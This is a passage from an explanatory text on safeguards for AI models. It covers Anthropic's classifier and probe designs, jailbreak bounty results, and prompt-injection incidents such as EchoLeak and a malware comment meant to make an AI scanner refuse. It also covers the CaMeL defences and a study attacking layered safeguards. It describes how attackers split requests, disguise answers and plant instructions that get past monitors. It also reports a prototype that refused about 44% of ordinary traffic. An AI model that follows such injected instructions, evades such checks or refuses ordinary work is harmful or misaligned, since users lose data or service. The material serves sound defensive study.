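If a new threat appears, the developer can quickly change the rules and generate new examples. However, the two classifiers share a specification, and in the first version that outsiders tested, they and the guarded model were also all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers differed mainly in that one checked the prompt and the other checked the answer.

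### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier reads the whole prompt before Claude answers. The output classifier has to work while Claude is writing, because users see the text as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user has already seen the text up to that point.

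Each training example is an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Let p_k be the classifier's estimate after k tokens. Training minimises

L = λ·L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p_k for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. It is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Because the sum includes every token, training pushes the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the classifier a competent language model while it learns its new task, and λ sets the weight of L_NTP in the total loss.

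Sharma and colleagues considered defining p_k as either the score at token k alone or the highest score so far. If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the second definition gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the system works, since a threshold of 0.6 would end the answer at the second token regardless of the third score. But under the second definition, only the token with the highest score receives a training signal, which can make training unstable. They therefore began with the first definition and moved gradually to the second over the first three quarters of training.

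### Attacks by paid volunteers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. The participants knew how the system was built. They had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, and a grading program compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards.

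None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. Nine answered more than six. The best attacks mostly exploited the grading, for example by making the question more innocent or by producing very long answers that happened to earn points.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. It shows that very strict classifiers are hard to get past, but it was too strict to use in a commercial service.

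One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this error. Anderson's requirement that a system always invoke its checks covers this kind of fault, since a correct flag does not help if the system acts on it too late.

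Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| With an input classifier as well | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past Claude's own training, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. Checking whether their misses were independent would also require the output classifier's miss rate on its own. The first row is low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so even an unguarded model gave no harmful answer.

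### A version for everyday use

To build a more practical system, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. This result may be slightly inflated, because Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak collection, within limits on false alarms.

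The classifiers increased refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. People who asked about chemistry noticed more of a difference. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the broader constitution of the prototype, false alarms rose to about 1.74% of traffic.

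In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The challenge was to make the model answer eight questions, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Some of the successful strategies disguised the answer so that the output classifier would not recognise it.

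The public had an advantage over a real attacker because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company watching for attacks could have updated them. Even so, the demonstration took about as many hours as the private programme and had a different outcome, so the earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak was weak evidence that none existed.

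### Reading the prompt and the answer together

An exchange can be harmful even when the prompt and the answer each look harmless alone. A prompt can split a forbidden request into many innocent-looking pieces, which the model puts together while answering. An answer can also look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt, because its meaning depends on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that both kinds of attack could get past separate input and output classifiers. Anthropic had expected similar attacks when it built the 2025 system and had trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code, but this was not enough.

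This weakness arose because each classifier saw a different half of the exchange, so an attacker could put the harm in the connection between the halves. Validators with different views usually have different blind spots, but here an attacker could design exchanges that both classifiers would miss.

Such attacks make the guarded model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues remained concerned, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that weakens the model less.

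Their solution was an exchange classifier, which replaced both earlier classifiers. It reads the prompt first and then, as Claude writes the answer, reads each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. Cunningham and colleagues found that it needed no special training, so they used their input classifier for the job. Running it took 50% more compute than running the old pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

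An operator could keep a separate output classifier too, but Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier alone. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities in it about half as often as in the old pair. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of eight questions. Attackers found four attacks on the old pair that worked on all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. One validator that checks the whole exchange may therefore be better than two that each check half, although the numbers are small.

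### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a smaller classifier reads every exchange and refers the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a second classifier that decides whether to block them. If the first classifier costs a third as much to run as the second, the total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the cost of using the second on everything. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system cost less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier.

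A false alarm in the first stage does no harm to the user, since the second stage can overrule it. The first stage can therefore be much more suspicious than a classifier that blocks exchanges by itself. But a cascade blocks only what both stages flag, so an attack has to get past just one of them. The miss rate is

p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss)

If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10%, the cascade misses 11.8% when their misses are independent. It misses only 10% if the second stage would also have missed every attack that the first stage misses. Independence is therefore a disadvantage here, although it helps when either validator can block an attack alone. Adding a first stage to an existing classifier cannot catch more attacks at the same threshold, so its benefit is that it reduces computation. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to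 flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections.

Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on this cascade that worked on all eight questions in the required detail. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is important for interpreting their other results, because it shows that several hundred thousand attempts by paid volunteers can miss an attack that better-equipped people find.

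### A probe inside the guarded model

The final version uses a probe as its first stage. When Claude processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies every number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(w·ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t contains the activations at token t, w and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

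Training a probe on whole exchanges raises a difficulty. An exchange may have the label "harmful" although its first half is innocent, and another exchange with the same first half may be harmless throughout. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared half, when the right answer there is "harmless so far". Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

- They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm.
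- They gave each position a weight proportional to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the averaged score and τ is a setting that they fixed at 1.

If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 3, the last position receives 99.5% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, the probe gets almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. When the exchange is harmless, nearly the whole penalty falls on the false alarm at the end, which would have cut off the answer in live use. In tests on fixed attacks, the probe did best with both changes and worst with neither.

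In the complete system, the probe reads every exchange and sends those it finds suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the system combines the raw scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. An attacker who keeps the probe's score low can therefore avoid the external classifier.

### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues report the results for all four systems, with computing costs relative to the old pair of classifiers.

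| System | Guarded model | Computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
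| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The savings are large. In a later summary, Anthropic puts the final system's extra cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% by running it on a month of live traffic in "shadow" mode, in which it recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic calls this a drop of 87% from the first generation, but the comparison uses the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a small sample and a different constitution. Compared with the old design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

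The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because so few succeeded. If the final system were as vulnerable as the old pair, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. For the exchange classifier, the corresponding chance of finding two or fewer is about 21%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. A real improvement is therefore likely, but these results do not establish which of the new systems is best. The attempts are also not independent, since a participant may send thousands of prompts while developing one attack.

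The test conditions also changed. The classifiers protected different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The samples and the higher reward should have helped the attackers, but the lower payments may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes.

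Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the cascade either, but outside experts still broke it. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software created effective jailbreaks during development, as had happened in the 128-token case.

### Whether the probe and the classifier miss different attacks

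The probe and the external classifiers were trained on the same synthetic exchanges, and the probe's labels came from another classifier trained by the same method. Given the standard advice to use separate training data, one would expect the probe and the external classifiers to have much the same blind spots.

Cunningham and colleagues compared three validators on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack campaigns: the probe, a small external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small classifier about a third the size of the small one. They set each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the extra-small classifier and slightly more than the small one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

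The researchers then ranked the attacks by each validator's score and compared the rankings. The small classifier's ranking was less similar to the probe's than to the extra-small classifier's. Consistent with this, averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the scores of the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

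A likely reason is that the probe uses different information. The external classifiers form their own representation of the text, while the probe takes as input the representation the guarded model uses to write its answer. If so, shared training data matters less when validators process the input differently. The experiment cannot separate this from other differences, such as the probe's much simpler form.

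Cunningham and colleagues describe the errors of the probe and the classifier as more independent, but a correlation between rankings differs from the miss correlation φ because it reflects the order of all 7,000 exchanges, most of which every validator catches. At a miss rate of 1.4%, a validator misses only about 100 exchanges, and two validators could rank the other 6,900 very differently and still miss the same 100. The improvement from combining the scores is better evidence, because averaging could not help much if both validators gave low scores to the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

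The attacks were also fixed in advance and not designed to fool the probe. Work on image detectors showed how much this can matter. Anthropic argues that manipulating Claude's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its answers, but whether that is true depends on the kind of attack. The tests of seven safeguards around one chat model, described below, also support this for probes.

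### Classifiers on the Claude models of 2026

Anthropic now uses classifiers for more than weapons. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, released in June, had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told. A false alarm therefore inconveniences the user less than it would if the request were refused, which may be why Anthropic accepted alarms in up to 5% of sessions.

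Later models kept these protections, according to the system cards in which Anthropic describes each model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same expanded biological safeguards, plus cybersecurity classifiers with a temporarily wider safety margin while Anthropic works on their false alarms. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5 follow the design of the 2026 paper, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model judges the conversations the probe flags.

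By November, Anthropic had reduced the number of blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but less strict safeguards.

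Anthropic has also added a check that Claude performs itself, so the check is not separate from the model at all. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each response, then assesses whether the conversation was harmful and gives a priority score for human reviewers. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation, and the check improves whenever the model does.

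On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both overlooked do not count as misses. The guarded model is also the assessor, so an attacker who convinces Claude that a request is legitimate may also keep it from flagging the conversation. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

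## Assistants that read untrusted email and web pages

Anthropic's classifiers look for material that is dangerous regardless of who asks for it, but a prompt injection often contains no such material. "Please send the signed contract to our new auditor" is an ordinary line in an email between colleagues. It becomes an attack only if an assistant with access to the mailbox treats it as an instruction from its user. A validator that reads the email therefore has to predict how the guarded model will respond, which depends on the model, the user's request and the actions the assistant can take.

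The validator may also be unable to interpret text that the assistant can. The assistant is usually the most capable model in the system, and it can translate, decode and combine passages that a smaller validator cannot understand. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) describes malicious instructions that stayed encrypted until the assistant decoded them after the check.

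### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails, files and messages that the employee can read. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider make Copilot leak confidential data by sending the employee a single email. If the employee later asked a question for which Copilot retrieved that email, the data could leak without the employee clicking on anything.

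According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, three checks stood in the way:

- A classifier looked for signs of prompt injection in the text that Copilot was about to read.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers.
- A browser policy let the page that displayed the answer load content only from approved addresses.

The attack got past all three of Copilot's checks, which were a learned classifier, a rule-based link filter and a browser policy. Only one of these was a learned model, so a shared base model or shared training data cannot explain the result. The classifier misjudged the email, and the link filter and browser policy each left a way for data to get out. Reddy and Gujral's timeline lists the defeat of the classifier and the link filter before that of the browser policy. If the researchers did defeat the checks one at a time, each check added to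 the total effort rather than multiplying it, and the differences between the checks protected Copilot less than one might expect.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published the details, and knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it.

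A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make Deep Research collect sensitive data from the inbox and send it to an attacker. The request carrying the data came from the service's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network might have had no record of it. Even a good output check in either of those places could have missed the leak. The developers fixed the flaw in August 2025.

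Reddy and Gujral recommend marking all text from outside the company and instructing the model never to follow commands in it. This defence relies on the model it is meant to protect, which may follow the commands anyway. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting, a defence of this type, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With spotlighting, the average success rate of five fixed attacks fell from 33% to 29%.

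### A comment that stops the scanner

An attacker who cannot make a text look harmless may instead try to stop the validator from returning a verdict. The security company ESET found an example in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware and includes a request for help with building a nuclear weapon, written as a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script.

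Companies increasingly use language models as validators that scan files for malicious code. Most of these models refuse requests about nuclear weapons. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) explains that a comment about nuclear weapons, placed before the malicious lines in a file, was meant to make the scanner refuse and stop before it reached them. Whether the refusal does damage depends on how the surrounding software treats a file without a verdict. If it lets the file through because the scanner reported no problem, the scanner has failed open.

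ESET inferred the purpose from the comment and does not describe a scanner that refused. The case is therefore evidence that attackers expect some validators to fail open, but only weak evidence of how many do. ESET also mentions similar attempts by other attackers. One malicious software package told any model reading it to report the package as clean. Another repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its input limit before the malicious part.

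ITmedia (2026) reports that ESET advises treating a missing verdict as a reason for further checks and never letting one language model decide alone whether code is safe. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), ESET's Juraj Janosik adds that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than another AI model. One such layer is a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the defender runs a suspicious file and watches what it does. The comment should not affect a sandbox, because it does nothing when the script runs.

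### The cost of discarding documents

Failing closed does little harm when the whole file comes from the attacker, but it does more when an injection sits in a document the user needs. As He and colleagues point out, a model can refuse a jailbreak, but with a prompt injection it has to ignore one passage while using the text around it.

PromptGuard is a classifier that looks for injections in whatever the assistant retrieves. When it flags a document, the system discards the whole document. It was tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday tasks in email, messaging, travel and banking, against ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers separating the parts of a conversation. PromptGuard reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-4B from 194 out of 420 to one, but the assistant completed only 16% of the users' tasks, compared with 32% without any defence.

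The tasks failed because PromptGuard correctly flagged the documents and removed the data along with the injection. False alarms were not the cause, since on 97 tasks without an attack, the assistant completed 62 with PromptGuard, two more than without it. A designer who measured only misses and false alarms would have overlooked these failures.

The results for the other attacks were similar. PromptGuard stopped two older attacks completely, but the assistant completed less than 20% of the tasks under each. PromptGuard missed far more injections under an attack that imitates descriptions of the assistant's tools. It reduced that attack's success rate only from 42% to 31%, and the assistant completed 36% of the tasks. An attacker can also use the filter to block a document that the user needs, by planting an injection that the filter is sure to recognise, for example in a comment below a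 product page.

### Attackers who keep trying

These tests used fixed attacks, which tend to make a detector look more effective than it is. Adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defeated twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half of the time against each of the eight injection defences tested.

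Developers can also train the guarded model itself to ignore injections, usually by attacking it with an automated tool and training it on the attacks that worked. A study by He and colleagues compared two such tools on Qwen3-4B. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. After training on the larger collection, the model still followed the attacker's instructions in up to 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 after training on the smaller one. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four comparisons.

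Their explanation is that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the assistant that the user's task is already finished, it repeats that trick in new words. The same problem could affect the data used to train or test a validator. If 7,000 test attacks are versions of a few tricks, a low miss rate on them is weak evidence that the validator will catch other kinds of attack.

He and colleagues then developed PIPETTE, a training method that rewards the attacking tool for finding new strategies. Searches that rewrote an injection about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against models trained with PIPETTE. Before the training, they succeeded on 92.5% against one of those models, GPT-OSS-20B. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks on them had already worked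 against an unprotected model, so the rates are not typical of everyday use. However, the attacking program was a small model with no instructions about how PIPETTE works, so an attacker who knew the method and had a better model might succeed more often.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for combining signals that work by different mechanisms, but EchoLeak got past three such signals. The paper also suggests, more promisingly, that the defences that hold up best tend to rely on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. The sender of an email can choose its wording but cannot make it a request from the user.

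### Planning without reading the email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this difference. It grew out of a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to divide an assistant into two language models so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. A tool is any function through which the assistant acts, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message.

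CaMeL has three main parts:

- The planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
- The reading model extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools, and its answer must have a prescribed form, for example that of an email address.
- The interpreter is an ordinary program that carries out the plan. It records where every value came from and who may read it, and before each use of a tool it checks these records against a written policy.

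Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker sent this email and hid two instructions in it, one to treat the attacker's address as Bob's and another to forward the month's invoices.

1. The planning model writes a plan with three steps: fetch the latest email, find Bob's address in it, and send a reminder to that address. It has not seen the email, so the attacker cannot add a step.
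2. The interpreter fetches the email and marks the text as untrusted.
3. The reading model looks for the address. It cannot forward any invoices, because it has no tools and the plan has no such step. But it may believe the first instruction and return the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and marks it as untrusted too, since it comes from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter consults the policy for outgoing email, which requires a trusted recipient. The address is not on the user's list, so the assistant asks the user to approve it.

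The example also shows why Willison's original design was not enough. Separating the models stops the attacker from changing the plan, but the attacker can still change the data that the plan uses. Without the last two steps, the reminder would go to the attacker. If the plan had attached a confidential file, the record of who may read the file would be a second reason for the interpreter to stop.

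The interpreter checks only whether an untrusted source has determined something that the policy reserves for trusted ones. It does not detect that the address is false, and would ask the same question if the email were honest and Bob had a new address. This task is simpler than the reading model's, much as the runtime supervisors in aircraft check something simpler than the network they guard. The email's wording cannot sway the check, because the interpreter does not process the email's meaning.

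The two language models can be copies of the same model and share every weakness, because neither has to catch the other's mistakes. CaMeL accepts that the reading model may be completely fooled and limits what can happen as a result. Willison finds this much more convincing than adding another classifier. He argues that a detector that catches 99% of injections is a failure by the standards of computer security.

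The division can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the user's own computer could read the email. The company that runs the planning model would then never receive the email's contents.

### How well CaMeL works

According to Willison, CaMeL's developers say that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks, but this figure needs some caution because their reference for CaMeL leads to a paper on a different subject. He et al. ran CaMeL themselves on Qwen3-4B, along with PromptGuard and a similar classifier called PIGuard. The first two columns are averages over five fixed attacks.

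| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 699 in 2,100 to 36. When there was no attack, the assistant completed four fewer of the 97 tasks with CaMeL than without it, a difference too small to mean much. With another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, it completed one more. Under attack, CaMeL completed more tasks than either classifier but fewer than the unprotected assistant. The comparison with the unprotected assistant is a little unfair to CaMeL, because that assistant sometimes completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

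PIPETTE did better than CaMeL in every column, but its developers made the comparison themselves and used fixed attacks, against which trained models appear strongest. CaMeL also needs a planning model that writes good programs, which a model with four billion parameters may not do reliably. The results therefore don't show that training the guarded model makes the separate interpreter unnecessary. A developer could also combine the two defences by using a model trained with PIPETTE inside CaMeL, where it would be less likely than an untrained one to return a false address.

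Some tasks do not suit CaMeL because the assistant cannot plan them in advance. If the user says "do whatever Julia asks for in her email", the email has to determine the actions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. He and colleagues note that CaMeL can also block legitimate actions whose details depend on what the assistant has read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that explicitly accepts this trade-off. Its designs protect an assistant by making it unable to perform arbitrary tasks.

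### Policies, approvals and misleading text

CaMeL's interpreter would enforce even a mistaken rule, so its protection depends on how well its policies are written. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must specify these policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds such rules hard to get right. In a company, the difficulty grows with the number of tools, because each has its own policy function. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole.

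Strict policies lead to frequent approval requests, and people who have to approve everything stop reading the requests. In the example, the attack fails only if the user notices that Bob's address looks wrong. Willison notes that experts make this mistake too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Tallam and Miller propose stricter approval for riskier actions. The assistant could read harmless data after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before changing something in the user's own files, and require stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the company. This should reduce the number of questions, but an email to a new address would still require one.

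CaMeL also doesn't check whether its answers are true. If a document contains the sentence "Forward this file to the finance department" with an attacker's address, a summary may repeat it, and the user may send the file to the attacker even though every action by the assistant complied with the policy. Tallam and Miller suggest a further check on the text of each answer. This would have to recognise misleading language, so it would bring back the kind of fallible detector that CaMeL was designed to avoid.

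CaMeL has two other gaps. It assumes that the user's request is safe, although a user may paste in text from somebody else. It may also reveal secrets indirectly. If a secret number determines how many times a plan repeats a harmless web request, anyone who can count the requests learns the number, even though the plan never sends it.

### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL checks each action just before it runs, so a long plan may fail at its last step, after the assistant has already made changes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the entire plan before any tool runs.

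The planning model's program is short and has a restricted form, so another program can turn it into a map of everything that might happen when it runs, including both branches of every decision. CaMeLoT labels each point on the map with the tool in use and the origin of the data. A value derived from several sources takes the label of the least trusted one. A model checker, which is a program that searches such maps systematically, then tests rules such as

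AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point of every possible run", so the rule forbids the assistant from ever sending money when the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. With a similar rule for email, the model checker would reject the plan in the example with Bob before the assistant opened the mailbox. The model checker also returns the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, which the planning model can use to write a better plan, perhaps one that looks Bob up in the user's contacts.

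Rules can also cover the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket to be resolved or passed on before the assistant finishes. CaMeL cannot easily express this rule, because no single action violates it.

The map simplifies the plan, for example by allowing any number of repetitions of a loop, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. CaMeL must still check facts that emerge only when the plan runs, such as the actual address in an email. CaMeLoT can also use a language model to translate a user's wishes into formal rules. A second program rejects rules that are malformed or refer to nonexistent tools, but a well-formed rule can still misstate the user's wishes, and the model checker would then enforce it.

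### Actions outside the rules

A simpler way to limit an assistant is to switch off features that an attacker could use. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode does this for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing, Deep Research and file downloads. An injection may still mislead the model, but the attacker should have fewer ways to get data out.

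TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a gap in ChatGPT's restrictions on web page previews, which it could display inside a conversation. OpenAI had isolated the previews from the rest of the application and required the user's approval for outside connections, but windows opened from a preview in a certain way escaped these restrictions. Check Point warned that an attacker could have used the gap to steal data or show a convincing fake login page. OpenAI has since closed the gap on its servers.

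The flaw was in ordinary web software, and a better language model would not have prevented it. Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke its security mechanism is hard to meet in an application with many features, each of which may give data a new way out. The same difficulty applies to CaMeL, whose interpreter checks every use of a tool. In EchoLeak, the data left when the application displayed Copilot's answer, and an interpreter would have stopped that only if its designers had treated displaying an answer as an action and written a policy for it.

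## Seven safeguards around one chat model, attacked separately and together

The EchoLeak email got past three quite different checks, but a single case cannot show how often different safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this for jailbreaks. They put seven safeguards around a small open chat model, Vicuna-7B, and attacked them separately and then in several combinations.

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it does |
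|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | The prompt | Blocks prompts that contain improbable stretches of text |
| Token-anomaly filter | The prompt | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens, judged by a simple statistic |
| Early probe | Activations in an early layer of Vicuna | Blocks prompts that it scores as harmful |
| Middle probe | Activations in a middle layer of Vicuna | Blocks prompts that it scores as harmful |
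| Guard model | The prompt and the answer | Blocks either one if it looks harmful |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Nothing | Adds instructions that make Vicuna readier to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Vicuna's answers to four slightly garbled copies of the prompt | Returns a refusal if most of the answers are refusals, and otherwise one of the other answers |

The priming prompt and the aggregator are not validators, because they change what Vicuna reads or returns instead of blocking it.

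The attacker wanted answers to 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. In the main attack, an automated search produced many versions of a prompt, kept the most promising ones and varied them further. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and tested candidate prompts against it. Each search started from the prompts found in an attack on unprotected Vicuna, so the total search time was longer than in that attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. An automatic grader classified the answers as harmful or not.

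### What each safeguard stopped

The table gives the share of attempts that got a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | Main attack | Fixed suffix added to every request | Plain requests | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 32% | 7% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 32% | 7% | 24% |
| Early probe | 75% | 32% | 3% | 21% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 29% | 3% | 21% |
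| Guard model | 3% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 5% | 3% | 19% |

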